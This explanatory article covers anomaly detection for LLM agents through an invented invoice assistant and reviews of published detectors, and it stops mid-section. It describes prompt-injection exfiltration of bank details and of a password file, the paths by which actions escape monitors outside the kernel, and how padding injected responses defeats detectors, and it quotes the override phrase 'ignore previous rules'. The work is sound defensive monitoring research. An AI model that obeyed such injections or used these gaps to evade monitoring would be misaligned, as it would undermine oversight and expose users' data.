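# Anomaly detection for software with an embedded language model

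## Software with a language model inside, and what anomaly detection assumes

Anomaly detection finds faults and attacks by comparing behaviour with a record of normal behaviour. It suits conventional programs because they do a limited range of things. A payroll program opens the same few files and contacts the same database every month. A few weeks of recording capture most of what it will ever do, so a connection to an unfamiliar address stands out.

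An LLM application is software that calls a large language model while it runs and uses the output. It has no fixed repertoire of behaviour. The programmer supplies a model, some instructions and perhaps a set of tools. The model generates new output for each request, and that output determines what text appears and often which actions follow. Two identical requests can lead to different files, messages and network connections, all of them legitimate. How much of anomaly detection still works depends on which parts of the behaviour repeat.

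### Four steps and a hypothesis

In anomaly detection, an operator records the program at work and uses the recordings to build a baseline, which is a description of normal behaviour. The baseline can be as simple as a list of network addresses or as complex as a trained statistical model. The detector then gives new behaviour an anomaly score, which measures its distance from the baseline, and raises an alarm if the score exceeds a threshold.

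*An Intrusion-Detection Model*, published by Dorothy Denning in 1987, set out the general form of anomaly detection. It describes a system that uses metrics and statistical models to profile how subjects (users, or programs acting for them) behave towards objects such as files. The system uses rules to learn from audit records and detect abnormal behaviour. The model is independent of any particular computer, weakness or type of intrusion. It assumes that security violations show up in audit records as abnormal patterns of use. For that to hold, normal behaviour has to be regular enough to describe, and harmful behaviour has to fall outside the description. Both conditions are harder to meet in LLM applications.

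Misuse detection, by contrast, flags behaviour that matches a description of a known attack, for example a retrieved document containing "ignore previous rules". It works from the first day but misses any attack that nobody has described yet. An operator can also check behaviour against a written specification. If the rules forbid e-mail to outside addresses, every such e-mail is a violation, however often it happens. Such rules are hard to write when people use the software precisely because it can handle requests nobody foresaw. Anomaly detection needs neither attack descriptions nor written rules, but it flags unusual behaviour whether or not that behaviour is harmful.

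### Agents, tool calls and an invoice assistant

Some LLM applications only display text, while agents also take actions. *Detecting Shadow AI* (Canale and Soulis, 2026), a study of unapproved agents on company computers, defines an agent as software that calls a language model, runs a loop that turns the model's output into actions, and has tools that act on its environment, such as a command shell or the file system. Both a script of a few dozen lines and a commercial coding assistant can meet this definition.

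A tool call is one request by an agent to a function outside the model. It has a tool name, arguments and a response. Many agents make their calls through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard that Anthropic released in 2024. According to Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026), monthly downloads of MCP's development kits have passed 400 million, a fourfold increase within the year. In the Model Context Protocol's *Architecture overview*, the AI application is the host, and it opens one client for each server, a program that offers tools or data. The client requests the server's list of tools and receives each tool's name, description and required argument format. To use a tool, the client sends a call with the tool's name and arguments. The MCP documentation calls tools "model-controlled" because the model can discover and invoke them itself.

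The common format makes monitoring easier because one recorder can log every call. But a server can add or alter tools while the application is running, so even the list of possible actions may change after a baseline is set.

Tools also make prompt injection more dangerous. In prompt injection, an attacker places text in data the model reads so that the model treats it as an instruction. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-enabled Applications Require System-Level Threat Monitoring*, describe an agent that searches a mailbox and gets back a message containing a claim that the search failed and a request to delete a project folder. Nobody has broken into the agent's computer in this example, since the agent was supposed to read the e-mail.

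In an invented example, an accounts department has an invoice assistant with four tools: `read_mail`, `query_suppliers` (which looks up a supplier's record, including bank details), `write_file` and `send_mail`. An employee asks it to process the latest invoice from a supplier named Halden Paper. A run is one execution from request to finish, and its trace is the record of its events. Three runs of this request follow.

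| Step | Run A, benign | Run B, benign | Run C, harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | `read_mail`: "Halden Paper invoice" | `query_suppliers`: "Halden" | `read_mail`: "Halden Paper invoice" |
| 2 | `query_suppliers`: "Halden Paper" | `read_mail`: newest message from Halden | `query_suppliers`: "Halden Paper" |
| 3 | `write_file`: invoice record | `read_mail`: the earlier purchase order | `write_file`: invoice record |
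| 4 | `send_mail`: to the accounts team | `write_file`: invoice record | `send_mail`: to an outside address |
| 5 | | `send_mail`: to the accounts team | |

In run C the invoice e-mail contained an injected sentence asking for the supplier's bank details to go to an "auditor". The assistant complied.

Suppose the detector compares only the order of the tools. Yagubyan (2026), in *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?*, measures the similarity of two tool sequences $s$ and $t$ as

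$$1 - \frac{\text{EditDist}(s,t)}{\max(|s|,|t|)},$$

where the edit distance is the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one sequence into the other. Turning run A into run B takes two edits, and the longer run has five steps, so their similarity is 0.6. Runs A and C have the same sequence, so theirs is 1. With run A as its baseline, this detector would find the honest run odd and the theft perfectly normal.

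A and C differ only in one argument, the recipient. The recipient is part of the run's content (the text of arguments, responses and messages), whereas tool names, sizes, order and timing are metadata. Recording recipients would help here, but it would help less if the assistant also wrote to suppliers, because a new address might then just mean a new supplier. A worse problem is that a monitor cannot distinguish some programs by anything it records.

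### Counting a detector's mistakes

Suppose the accounts department tests a better detector on 50 attacks and 1,000 benign runs, with these results:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks | 40 | 10 | 50 |
| Benign runs | 20 | 980 | 1,000 |

The true-positive rate is the share of attacks that the detector flags, here 40 out of 50, or 80%. The false-positive rate is the share of benign cases that it flags, 20 out of 1,000, or 2%. Lowering the threshold can only raise these rates or leave them where they are. (A 2% false-positive rate sounds small, but where attacks are rare it can still mean that most alarms are false.)

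To compare detectors without fixing a threshold, researchers use the AUROC, the area under a curve that plots the true-positive rate against the false-positive rate at every possible threshold. It equals the chance that a randomly chosen attack scores higher than a randomly chosen benign case, with ties counting half:

$$\text{AUROC} = P(S_{\text{attack}} > S_{\text{benign}}) + \tfrac{1}{2}P(S_{\text{attack}} = S_{\text{benign}}).$$

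Guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. With distance from run A as the score, the invoice runs A, B and C score 0, 0.4 and 0. The attack scores the same as one benign run and lower than the other, so the AUROC is 0.25, worse than guessing. Three invented runs aren't evidence about real detectors, but they show that a score can measure variation accurately and still be useless for finding harm.

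*Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) tested ways of detecting changes to a hosted model, using 290 altered copies of five small models. Its method reached an AUROC of 0.915, compared with 0.670 for an earlier method. AUROC averages over all thresholds, including some that would flag half of all benign cases, so an operator still needs the two error rates at the threshold in use.

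### Why the same request gives different runs

Some of the variation is deliberate. A language model assigns a number $z_i$ to every candidate for the next token (a word or piece of a word), and the serving software draws one at random with probability

$$P(i,T) = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}.$$

$T$ is the temperature. With only two candidate tokens, whose values are 2 and 1, the model picks the higher-valued one 73% of the time at temperature 1 and 88% of the time at 0.5. That probability approaches 100% as the temperature approaches zero. One different token near the start can change everything after it, including which tool the agent calls.

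Setting the temperature to zero doesn't make the output repeatable on ordinary servers, although it should. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports a 2025 experiment in which a large open model received the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero. The model produced 80 distinct completions, and the most common one appeared 78 times. All 1,000 completions were identical for the first 102 tokens. They diverged at the next token, where 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 gave it as "New York City".

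This happens because computers round after each addition, so $(a+b)+c$ can differ slightly from $a+(b+c)$. A server processes requests from many users in a batch, and the order in which it adds numbers changes with the batch size, which depends on how busy the server is. Other users' traffic therefore changes the last digits of a calculation, and occasionally this changes which token the model picks when two are almost equally likely. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports that the number and version of the graphics processors can also change responses. Reasoning models are affected most, because a small early difference can grow into a different chain of thought.

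Thinking Machines Lab removed this source of variation by rewriting the routines so that the order of addition no longer depends on batch size. All 1,000 completions then came out identical, but a test workload that had taken 26 seconds took 42. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) later reported a smaller average slowdown of about 34%. Only whoever runs the server can make this change, and it makes outputs repeatable only for identical inputs. No two invoices are identical, and even a changed date in the prompt makes a new input.

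Tool calls also vary between runs. Yagubyan ran six models ten times each on 19 office tasks, for 1,140 runs at temperature 1. The tools were simulations that always returned the same answer to the same call, so every difference came from the model. On a scale where 1 means complete agreement, tool sequences had an average similarity of 0.87 and arguments scored 0.69. The final text matched exactly in under 5% of cases. Ten runs of a task gave between 1.6 and 3.3 distinct tool sequences on average, depending on the model. *When Agents Disagree With Themselves* (2026), with 8,000 runs on identical inputs, found a similar range of 2.3 to 4.2 distinct action sequences.

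Metadata is fairly regular, which partly helps anyone building a baseline. But run C differs from run A only in an argument, and arguments vary more than metadata. Yagubyan describes argument variation as benign because it did not predict whether a task failed, but the tasks were ordinary office work with no attacker involved. Yagubyan also proposes checking only the first two calls of a run, because 60% of divergences begin there. However, even the hard tasks averaged just three calls, so the first two were most of the run. That check would pass run C because the harm comes at the end of the run.

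Behavior varies more when requests are open-ended. In Yagubyan's measurements, argument agreement fell from 0.72 on well-specified tasks to 0.52 on deliberately vague ones, such as helping to prepare for tomorrow's meetings. Sequence similarity fell from 0.89 to 0.79.

Averages over many runs are much steadier than single runs. *MemCode* (2026), which tests a memory system for agents, repeated a 1,540-question benchmark six times at temperature zero, and the best and worst totals were 13 questions apart. In *MM-ToolSandBox* (2026), a benchmark for agents that work with images, the success rate varied across complete reruns with a standard deviation of 1.21 percentage points for one model and 0.70 for another. Both papers measured success rates, and two agents can succeed equally often while doing different things. Still, these results suggest that a group of runs may have a usable baseline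 even if a single run does not.

All this variation occurs even when the system stays the same, which it rarely does in practice. Someone may edit the system prompt (the standing instructions sent with every request), or the documents available for retrieval may change. Zhang and colleagues describe a legal agent that starts citing superseded cases after a faulty refresh adds outdated case law to its document index, though nobody has changed the model or the code.

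The model can change too. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) defines a silent update as a change that materially affects a deployed system's behaviour and is not publicly disclosed. The change can be to the model's weights, the system prompt, a safety filter or the routing of requests. All nine providers examined in the paper offer dated or otherwise versioned model names, but only two publish a central list showing which dated version a general name currently points to. DeepSeek has served several successive models under the single name `deepseek-chat` since May 2024.

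Disclosing a model change doesn't always help the software that depends on the model. In October 2026, Google began redirecting requests for gemini-3.7-flash to gemini-3.8-flash. *Auditing a Moving Target* (2026) points out that the redirect appeared in the changelog but not in the model's responses, so an application that logged only responses would have missed it.

The effect on behaviour can be large. *Opaque Epistemic Mediation* (2026) reports scores between 10 and 92 from the web version of Grok 4 on one test prompt about pseudo-science in October 2025. Two weeks later, with no documented version change, the scores had settled between 70 and 75, while the average from the programming interface had not changed. Even providers can struggle to tell a change from noise. In August 2025, users began reporting worse answers from Claude, which were caused by three infrastructure bugs. Anthropic's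 *A postmortem of three recent issues* acknowledges that the first reports were hard to distinguish from normal variation in feedback.

### What "normal is unknown" can mean

People say that normal behaviour is unknown in at least three different situations, and what helps in one can be wasted effort in another.

Perhaps nobody has measured it, because the department installed the invoice assistant on Monday and has no traces yet. This is an ordinary shortage of data, which the department can fix by recording runs, on test invoices or under supervision, until it has enough.

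The behaviour may also be too varied to enumerate. The department might have a year of traces and still see new runs with patterns that none of the old ones contain. The operator can distinguish this from a shortage of data by tracking, as recordings accumulate, how often a run shows a tool sequence never seen before. If that share falls towards zero, more recording will solve the problem. If it levels off well above zero, the operator needs a coarser description of behaviour, or a rule. The result depends heavily on the level of description. In Yagubyan's runs, the final text was nearly always new, while ten runs of one task yielded only two or three tool sequences. An even coarser description, such as "The assistant sends supplier records only to colleagues", might hold across every benign run the department has.

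Finally, normal behaviour may change faster than anyone measures it. For example, a baseline that was right in March can be out of date in April because the provider has pointed the model's name at a new version. Recording for longer can then make the baseline worse, because the older traces come from a system that no longer exists. It helps to pin a dated model version where the provider offers one, to store the versions of the prompt, the tools and the document index with every trace, and to rebuild the baseline when any of them changes.

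Chauvin and colleagues queried 189 hosted models every hour for more than four months to look for likely changes. They found 11 among 71 models hosted by Chutes, or 0.8 a year per model, and 9 among 14 models hosted by Fireworks, or 2.2 a year per model. Their test cannot distinguish a new model from new hardware or serving software, so some of those changes may have made no difference to an application. Even at the Fireworks rate, a model goes more than five months between changes on average, so a baseline that takes two weeks to build would usually stay valid for months, and weekly edits to the system prompt would threaten it more than these changes do.

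## Recording runs and learning a baseline from them

A baseline can't include what nobody recorded. In run C, the invoice assistant mailed a supplier's bank details to an outside address. The chance of detecting this depends first on where the operator records the run. Operators usually record at one or more of four places, and a single `send_mail` call leaves evidence at each.

### One e-mail in four records

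Suppose `send_mail` is a small program on the assistant's own machine, and it passes each message to the company mail server over an encrypted connection. The last call of run C then produces these records:

| Record | What it contains | What it lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Model text | The injected sentence, and the model's request to call `send_mail` with an outside recipient | Whether the message went out, and whatever else the tool did |
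| Tool-call log | Tool name, recipient, message, response, time | Why the model made the call, and any action outside the logged tools |
| System calls | The program that ran, the files it opened, its connection to the mail server | Recipient and message, which the program encrypts before sending |
| Network flow | Two addresses, byte counts, start time and duration | Recipient, message, and which program or tool made the connection |

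A system call is a program's request to the operating system's kernel, for example to open a file or start another program. A network flow is a summary of one connection without its contents.

Run A's legitimate e-mail and run C's e-mail go through the same program to the same mail server, so their system calls and network flows look nearly identical. This data doesn't contain the recipient, so no algorithm can recover it from there. To detect this attack, the operator needs the model text or the tool-call log.

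Other attacks leave their evidence at the operating-system level. If the assistant had a fifth tool for running scripts, the tool-call log might hold a single entry for a script that opens 50 files and starts three other programs. *Agent-Warden* (2026), which describes a system for tracking processes and files from inside the kernel, notes that the application's own trace may omit operations by generated scripts, native binaries and child processes. Tracing in the kernel captures those operations but doesn't show which request they belong to.

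Zheng, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *AgentSight*, join the two views. Their recorder uses eBPF, a Linux facility for running small, safety-checked programs inside the kernel. One probe attaches to the read and write functions of the encryption library, where the traffic between agent and model is still (or already) in plain text. Other probes record new processes, opened files and connections. The recorder then links kernel events to model responses by three clues:

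- process lineage, which ties a child process to the agent that started it, however many steps back;
- timing, with a window of 100 to 500 milliseconds after a model response;
- matching arguments, such as a file name that appears in the model's response and again in a system call.

Finally, a second language model reads the joined record and judges whether the actions fit the stated goal.

Recording adds little to an agent's running time. On three programming jobs with the coding agent Claude Code, each repeated three times with and without the recorder, AgentSight added 3.4% to the time for reading a code repository, 4.9% for writing code and 0.4% for compiling, an average of 2.9%. There is much less evidence on detection. In one staged attack, a project's README file led the agent to a web page with a hidden prompt, and the agent read the machine's password file and sent it to a collection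 server. AgentSight captured 521 events and merged them into 37, and the second model rated the result as an attack with high confidence. This was a single attack with no benign runs for comparison, so there is no false-positive rate to report.

How much a recorder misses depends on its position, and Toyoda, Leung and Bhuvaneswari (2026), in *guardscope*, worked this out for runtime controls, meaning software that checks an agent's actions and can block them. They listed 15 paths by which a model's decision can take effect and eight arrangements of controls, one of which has no control at all. A recorder at the same point would have the same view. By their analysis, a gateway in front of web-based tool servers reliably checks one of the 15 paths. Routing every tool server through the gateway raises that to three, and permission checks inside the agent program cover five. A control in the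 kernel could cover 13. Five paths escape everything outside the kernel:

- file or network operations that the agent program performs directly;
- requests to a helper service on the same machine;
- jobs that the agent hands to a scheduler;
- processes that keep running after their tool call has returned;
- requests that a tool server sends back to the agent.

Toyoda and colleagues derived most of that table, then ran 15 fixed actions that exercise four of the paths, using a separate kernel sensor as the reference. With permission checks and a gateway both in place, eight of the 15 actions still took effect unchecked. ActPlane, the real kernel-level product they tried, also missed eight, including all seven tool calls, because it had no hook for them. A monitor in the kernel is in a position to observe every action, but the product an operator installs may not do so.

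For an invoice assistant with four tools and no way to run scripts, the tool-call log covers most of what matters. For a coding agent with a command shell, the operator also wants to record kernel events. Host intrusion detection has its own history of detectors that learn from sequences of system calls. The designs below mostly start from tool calls.

### From counts to a score

The simplest baseline counts which call follows which. To turn counts into a score, *Anomaly detection using surprisals* (2026) defines an anomaly as an observation with low probability under a specified model, and measures it by its surprisal, the negative logarithm of that probability. Cho, Cardenoso Fernandez and colleagues (2026), in *Automata from Agent Traces*, apply the same idea to agents. They estimate the probability that action $a$ follows action $q$ as

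$$\hat{P}(a \mid q) = \frac{C(q,a) + \alpha}{\sum_{a'} C(q,a') + \alpha|\mathcal{A}|},$$

where $C(q,a)$ counts how often $a$ followed $q$ in the recordings and $|\mathcal{A}|$ is the number of possible actions. With $\alpha = 1$ this is add-one smoothing, which treats every transition as if it had occurred once more than it did. Without it, a new transition would have probability zero and infinite surprise.

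Here are illustrative numbers for the invoice assistant. Its recordings contain 200 calls that come straight after `query_suppliers`:

| Next call | Times seen | Smoothed probability | Surprise, $-\ln \hat{P}$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| `write_file` | 190 | 191/204 | 0.07 |
| `query_suppliers` | 7 | 8/204 | 3.2 |
| `send_mail` | 3 | 4/204 | 3.9 |
| `read_mail` | 0 | 1/204 | 5.3 |

The three `send_mail` cases were legitimate, because a colleague wanted a supplier's phone number sent by e-mail. They score 3.9, not much lower than the 5.3 for an unseen transition. Run B, the legitimate run that looked up the supplier before reading the mail, contains that unseen transition. Run C again scores the same as run A, because changing the recipient doesn't change any transition.

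The gap between rare and unseen calls also depends on the smoothing constant $\alpha$, which has little to do with the assistant. With $\alpha = 0.01$ instead of 1, the same 200 observations give surprises of 4.2 for the rare call and 9.9 for the unseen one. Collecting more data is a better way to widen the gap. With 2,000 calls in the same proportions and add-one smoothing, the surprises are 4.2 and 7.6, and the absence of `read_mail` is stronger evidence that the assistant rarely calls it.

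An operator also has to combine the surprise values of a run's steps into one number. Averaging them dilutes a single surprising step more in a long run than in a short one. A run of twenty transitions, nineteen ordinary and one never seen before, averages 0.33, which is lower than the 1.03 for a run of four transitions with one rare but legitimate step. Cho and colleagues therefore record the average, the largest surprise in the run, the share of high-surprise steps, and the change between the first half and the second.

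They also give a bound on how many runs a transition baseline needs. If there are $r$ transitions and each turns up in at least a fraction $p$ of runs, then

$$N \geq \frac{1}{p}\ln\frac{r}{\delta}$$

independent runs will contain all of them with probability at least $1-\delta$. The invoice assistant has at most 20 transitions, counting the four possible first calls. To catch everything that occurs in 1% of runs, with 95% confidence, it needs about 600 runs. Behaviour that occurs in one run in a thousand needs about 6,000, which a small accounts department may never produce before something changes.

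Across twelve public datasets of real traces, Cho and colleagues needed only 7 to 43 states to describe the transition structure, and knowing the previous action removed 51% to 68% of the uncertainty about the next. But on most datasets the outcome to predict was whether the agent failed its task, and the share of a run that fitted the known transitions predicted this no better than chance, with an AUROC of about 0.5. Richer features did much better, reaching 0.941 on a telecoms customer-service benchmark and 0.894 on ATBench, the one dataset with safety labels. Those features include message lengths, error rates and surprise, and they were combined by a classifier trained on runs with known outcomes. An operator who has only benign recordings can't train that classifier. Cho and colleagues also concede that an adversarial run can pass if it keeps the usual pairs of actions, as run C does.

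### Adding conditions to the order

TraceAegis looks at arguments as well as order. Liu, Ruan and colleagues (2025), in *TraceAegis*, build it from benign tool-call logs in three steps.

It first assigns each tool a level in a hierarchy, based on the earliest position at which the tool appears in any run. It then adjusts the levels until they are consistent across runs. Tools on the same level may appear in any order. If the department had recorded both run A and run B, `read_mail` and `query_suppliers` would share a level and neither order would raise an alarm.

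Next, it cuts runs into short units that follow the hierarchy. For example, if a clinic assistant extracts symptoms, maps them to departments and then calls both orthopaedics and psychiatry, the run is split into two units, one for each department. This keeps the rules for different departments separate.

Finally, a language model writes a rule for each unit and merges rules with the same form. For example, "knee pain leads to orthopaedics" and "arm pain leads to orthopaedics" become one rule with two permitted conditions. When a new run arrives, TraceAegis checks whether its units have occurred before. If they have, a language model compares the run's details with the rules.

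A rule such as "after recording a supplier's invoice, mail the accounts team" would catch run C, as long as the summary kept the recipient. This improves on counting transitions, but the comparison is lenient. The published instructions tell the model to accept extra items and to treat two sets of conditions as matching if one pair of items matches. An e-mail addressed to both the accounts team and the "auditor" might therefore go undetected.

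Liu, Ruan and colleagues tested TraceAegis on two simulated assistants, one for clinic triage and one for procurement, each with 1,300 benign and 300 abnormal runs. They report F1, which combines precision (the share of alarms that are correct) with recall (another name for the true-positive rate):

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}.$$

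TraceAegis's best F1 was 0.965 for the clinic and 0.936 for procurement. The choice of language model matters a great deal. In the clinic tests, the reported precision and recall imply that TraceAegis flagged about 3% of benign runs with DeepSeek-V3 and about 36% with the smaller Gemma-3-27B. In procurement, it caught all 150 unfamiliar malicious sequences with every model tried. When the sequence was familiar and only the details were wrong, as they are in invoice run C, it caught 130 of 150 with the best model and 64 with Gemma.

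The company test was closer to real use. A red team (staff who play the attacker) targeted a production system that searches code for vulnerabilities, and TraceAegis detected 132 of 140 crafted path anomalies, or 94.3%. The attackers had either swapped the last two of five stages, so that the report came before the runtime check, or replaced an ordinary link with a script that opened an outside connection. The result doesn't include a false-positive rate on ordinary runs. Because the system follows a largely fixed workflow, the test is good evidence that learned order rules work where order is stable, but it provides little evidence about how they would work for an assistant that people use for many different tasks.

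### Comparing text by distance

A detector can also convert text into an embedding, which replaces hand-written rules with a list of numbers that a model computes so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The embeddings of the recorded texts form the baseline, and the anomaly score is some measure of a new text's distance from them. Several standard methods learn such a baseline from normal examples alone. A nearest-neighbour detector measures the distance to, for example, the third-closest recorded text. A one-class support vector machine learns a boundary around the normal embeddings. An autoencoder, a neural network trained to compress and reconstruct normal examples, scores a new example by its reconstruction error.

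Neural methods need more computation than simple detectors but may not perform better. In *Text-ADBench*, Xiao and Fan (2025) compared seven simple detectors and three deep ones, using 33 kinds of embedding and twelve test sets built from ordinary text collections. On embeddings from large language models, the deep detectors had no advantage over simple ones such as nearest neighbours.

The choice of embedding mattered far more. Averaged over detectors, the AUROC for finding spam among text messages ranged from 0.40 with an old word-based embedding to 0.91 with a fine-tuned Llama 2. The AUROC for the same Llama 2 model dropped to 0.79 when the researchers condensed each text into one list of numbers by averaging over all the words instead of using the final token.

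The type of anomaly mattered most. With the best embedding, average AUROC was 0.98 for detecting encyclopaedia entries from the wrong category, but 0.56, barely above chance, for detecting negative film reviews among positive ones. Embedding distance detects a change of subject much better than a change of attitude toward the same subject. These tests used documents, not agent traces, but the injected invoice e-mail seems similar to the film-review case, because a request to send bank details to an auditor is still about suppliers and bank details.

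*Trajectory Guard* (Advani, 2026) reports three attempts at an embedding baseline for agents, and the failures are as useful as the final result. The training data were 5,752 good plans from two public collections, one of written commands and one of structured tool calls.

The first attempt averaged the embeddings of all steps in a plan and looked for outliers. An autoencoder variant reached an F1 of 0.69, a one-class support vector machine 0.55, and an isolation forest, which scores points by how few random cuts separate them from the rest, 0.53. The synthetic test had 836 anomalies among 1,836 plans, so flagging every plan would have scored about 0.63, higher than two of the three methods. Averaging had diluted the effect of the bad step, as it did with surprise.

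The second attempt compared each plan with its task. Advani fine-tuned the embedding model to place a plan near its own task and away from other tasks, which raised F1 to about 0.82. The model still did not account for the order of steps, and training on one plan format could worsen its results on the other.

The final design keeps the task comparison and adds a recurrent network, which reads the steps in order, compresses them into 128 numbers and tries to reconstruct them. Training minimises

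$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{contrastive}} + 0.5\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{reconstruction}},$$

where the first term penalises a plan that lies closer to the wrong task and the second penalises poor reconstruction. F1 rose to 0.88 on the written commands and 0.94 on the tool calls. In a separate comparison on validation data, the task term alone scored 0.82, reconstruction alone 0.75, and both together 0.92. The detector takes 32 milliseconds per plan on a graphics processor. A general language model acting as judge did slightly better, at 0.95, but took 603 milliseconds.

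The detector still does worse on long plans. F1 falls from 0.96 for plans of two to five steps to 0.87 for plans of eleven or more. The detector also flagged 86% of 3,802 anomalous runs from a security benchmark and 92% of 184 failure logs from multi-agent systems. Neither set contained normal runs, so a detector that flagged everything would have scored 100% on both.

### Learning from faults

*TrajAD* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trains a monitor on examples of errors instead of learning a baseline of normal behaviour. The monitor is meant to identify the first faulty step, so that an agent can go back to just before it rather than start again.

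They took successful runs from a public collection and used a program to pick a step and insert a fault, such as flawed reasoning, a wrong tool, a pointless loop, or a signal that the task was finished which the agent then ignored. A language model then wrote a plausible continuation. Because the program chose the step and the fault, no one had to label them by hand. The final dataset had 63,484 runs, half normal and half faulty. People who checked 500 of them agreed with the labelled fault type in 96.2% of cases and with its position in 94.5%.

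A small open model, Qwen3-4B, reached an F1 of 70.4% on this test without special training and 81.8% after fine-tuning. Fine-tuning helped the model find the fault far more. It both named the right step and described it roughly correctly in 5.5% of cases before fine-tuning and 53.8% after. An operator who rolled back automatically based on the fine-tuned model's answers would still go to the wrong place, or for the wrong reason, nearly half the time.

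*Content-Aware Attack Detection in LLM Agent Tool-Call Traffic* (2026) compares the two designs and notes that TrajAD needs labels and a language model at detection time, while TraceAegis needs templates for each scenario. The faults in TrajAD's training set are errors and inefficiencies. None of them closely resembles run C, in which the assistant reasons, calls a real tool with valid arguments and finishes.

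### Do the results carry over?

The synthetic anomalies used for all three designs are fairly obvious. In one Trajectory Guard example, GPT-5 added "Search for new applications to download" to a telephone customer's list of requests. In one TraceAegis anomaly, the clinic's server recommends psychiatry for back pain. An attacker who wants bank details has good reason to be harder to notice. Generated data can also contain accidental clues unrelated to the fault.

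Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026), in *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, found such clues in two benchmarks. In AgentDrift, a synthetic collection of agent runs, the token "2026" occurred in 74% of benign training runs and in fewer than 5% of attacked ones. A detector based on word frequencies reached an AUROC of 0.999 on AgentDrift. In AgentDojo, which contains recorded runs of real models under prompt injection, five fixed attack phrases appeared in 99.6% of the compromised runs and in none of the benign ones. Searching for these phrases alone gave an AUROC of 0.998.

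Detectors trained on AgentDrift and tested on AgentDojo all scored between 0.47 and 0.52. One that used step embeddings fell from 0.998 on AgentDrift to 0.48 on AgentDojo. The same types of detector scored 0.74 to 0.996 when trained on other AgentDojo tasks, so the task itself was learnable. These detectors learned from labelled attacks, which a baseline built from benign runs doesn't have.

Some of what they had learned was also easy to fake. Several relied on the length of tool responses, which an injector controls. Adding 1,200 characters to the injected response in each attacked AgentDrift run cut one detector's true-positive rate from 77% to 3%, and a recurrent network's from 68% to zero. (Nobody checked whether the longer injections would still have fooled the agent.)

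Abbasi and colleagues tested their own detectors and a reimplementation of one published design, so their results don't prove that TraceAegis, Trajectory Guard or TrajAD would collapse in the same way. But the results do show that a score from a single benchmark is weak evidence. Of the eleven published evaluations they audited, including those of these three systems, six had no test on a second benchmark and five had only a partial one.

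Benign behaviour changes too, and new tools affect detection far more than new tasks do. The AgentDrift detectors did not get measurably worse on new tasks with familiar tools. But when Abbasi and colleagues hid tool names at test time to imitate new tools, the recurrent network's AUROC fell from 0.936 with every tool known to 0.674 with none known. At a fixed threshold, its false-positive rate rose from 4.5% to 74%. A simple detector that ignored tool names stayed at an AUROC of 0.830 throughout, so it was worse than the network when every tool was known and better when none were.

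This happened because the network had one input for "unknown tool" that no training run had used, so its value was arbitrary. Replacing a random fifth of the tool names with "unknown" during training kept the false-positive rate between 5% and 7%, although AUROC still fell to 0.794. Anyone training a detector for an assistant whose tool servers can add tools should do the same.

*Agent-Sentry* (2026) found a milder version of the problem in a system that blocks suspicious actions. On a new set of runs, both versions of the system still stopped more than 84% of attacks, but the share of benign work they allowed fell from 96.4% to 64.4% in one version and from 89.3% to 79.1% in the other. This was partly because benign runs contained tool sequences that were new to the system.

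TrajAD reports a more hopeful result for a model trained without any tasks in which an agent acts in a simulated physical world. The model's F1 on those tasks was 83.1%, against 83.8% with full training. Its score for locating the fault fell further, from 53% to 38%. But the same procedure inserted the faults in every domain, so the model may have learned to recognize that procedure.

### When the model changes underneath

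Silent updates to the model can make a baseline out of date even when the tools and tasks stay the same. According to *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026), Kirgis and colleagues tested ChatGPT-5 twice, two months apart, under the same model name and found that the balance of harmful to helpful behaviour in long conversations had reversed.

A change of model matters to a baseline mainly if it shifts the recorded features. Tool sequences seem fairly robust to such a change. Cho and colleagues built one transition structure from four models' runs on a customer-service benchmark, and it covered every model's runs completely. The models shared 80% to 92% of their main transitions, because the tools, tasks and instructions constrained them more than the choice of model did. But transition frequencies differed enough to matter. A failure predictor trained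 on one model's runs had an average AUROC of 0.786 on another's, compared with 0.877 on runs from the same model.

*OpenClawBench* (2026) provides similar evidence. Its trained detector scored only 0.026 lower on runs from a model that was not in its training data. However, a language model produced the labels, and the test covered only one held-out model with standard tools. Swapping one model for another is a bigger change than most updates, so a list of permitted transitions will probably still work after an ordinary update, though the surprise scores may need new counts.

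Baselines made from the model's own text are more fragile. *Recursive Governance* (2026) proposes a monitor that compares embeddings of an agent's written reasoning with a reference path, and accepts that a new model version can make the reference meaningless. Its remedy is to suspend the agent, discard the reference and the stored runs, build a new reference, and reinstate the agent only after it passes validation, with no exceptions for agents in the top two risk tiers. That is reasonable for a baseline of reasoning text, but it would be a heavy burden for an invoice assistant with a tool-call baseline, particularly when the operator can't always tell that the model has been updated.

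*Test Before You Deploy* (2026) recommends compatibility gates, a lighter procedure borrowed from software testing in which automatic checks block a model update until it meets set standards. The accounts department could keep 50 test invoices with simulated tools, run them several times on the new version, and compare the transitions, recipients and surprise scores with those from the old version before the new one handles real invoices. If only the wording has changed, the tool-call baseline can stay. If the new model habitually looks up suppliers first, the department needs new counts and probably a new threshold.

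Continuous retraining on last month's runs adds any unnoticed attack to the baseline, although it looks easier and does follow legitimate drift. If three copies of run C go unnoticed in March, the outside address is part of the baseline in April, and even a detector that records recipients will treat the fourth theft as routine. Someone should therefore review new recipients, tools and transitions before they enter the baseline, even if ordinary changes in frequency update automatically.

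## Detecting a change across many runs

Suppose that over the past year 2% of the invoice assistant's runs e-mailed an outside address, usually to confirm a payment date for a supplier. Another outside e-mail could be a routine confirmation or, as in run C, bank details sent to an "auditor". The model chooses its actions partly at random, so a single unusual run may be due to chance. But if the share rises to 5% over several hundred runs, something about the assistant, its data or its users has probably changed.

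### How many runs a comparison needs

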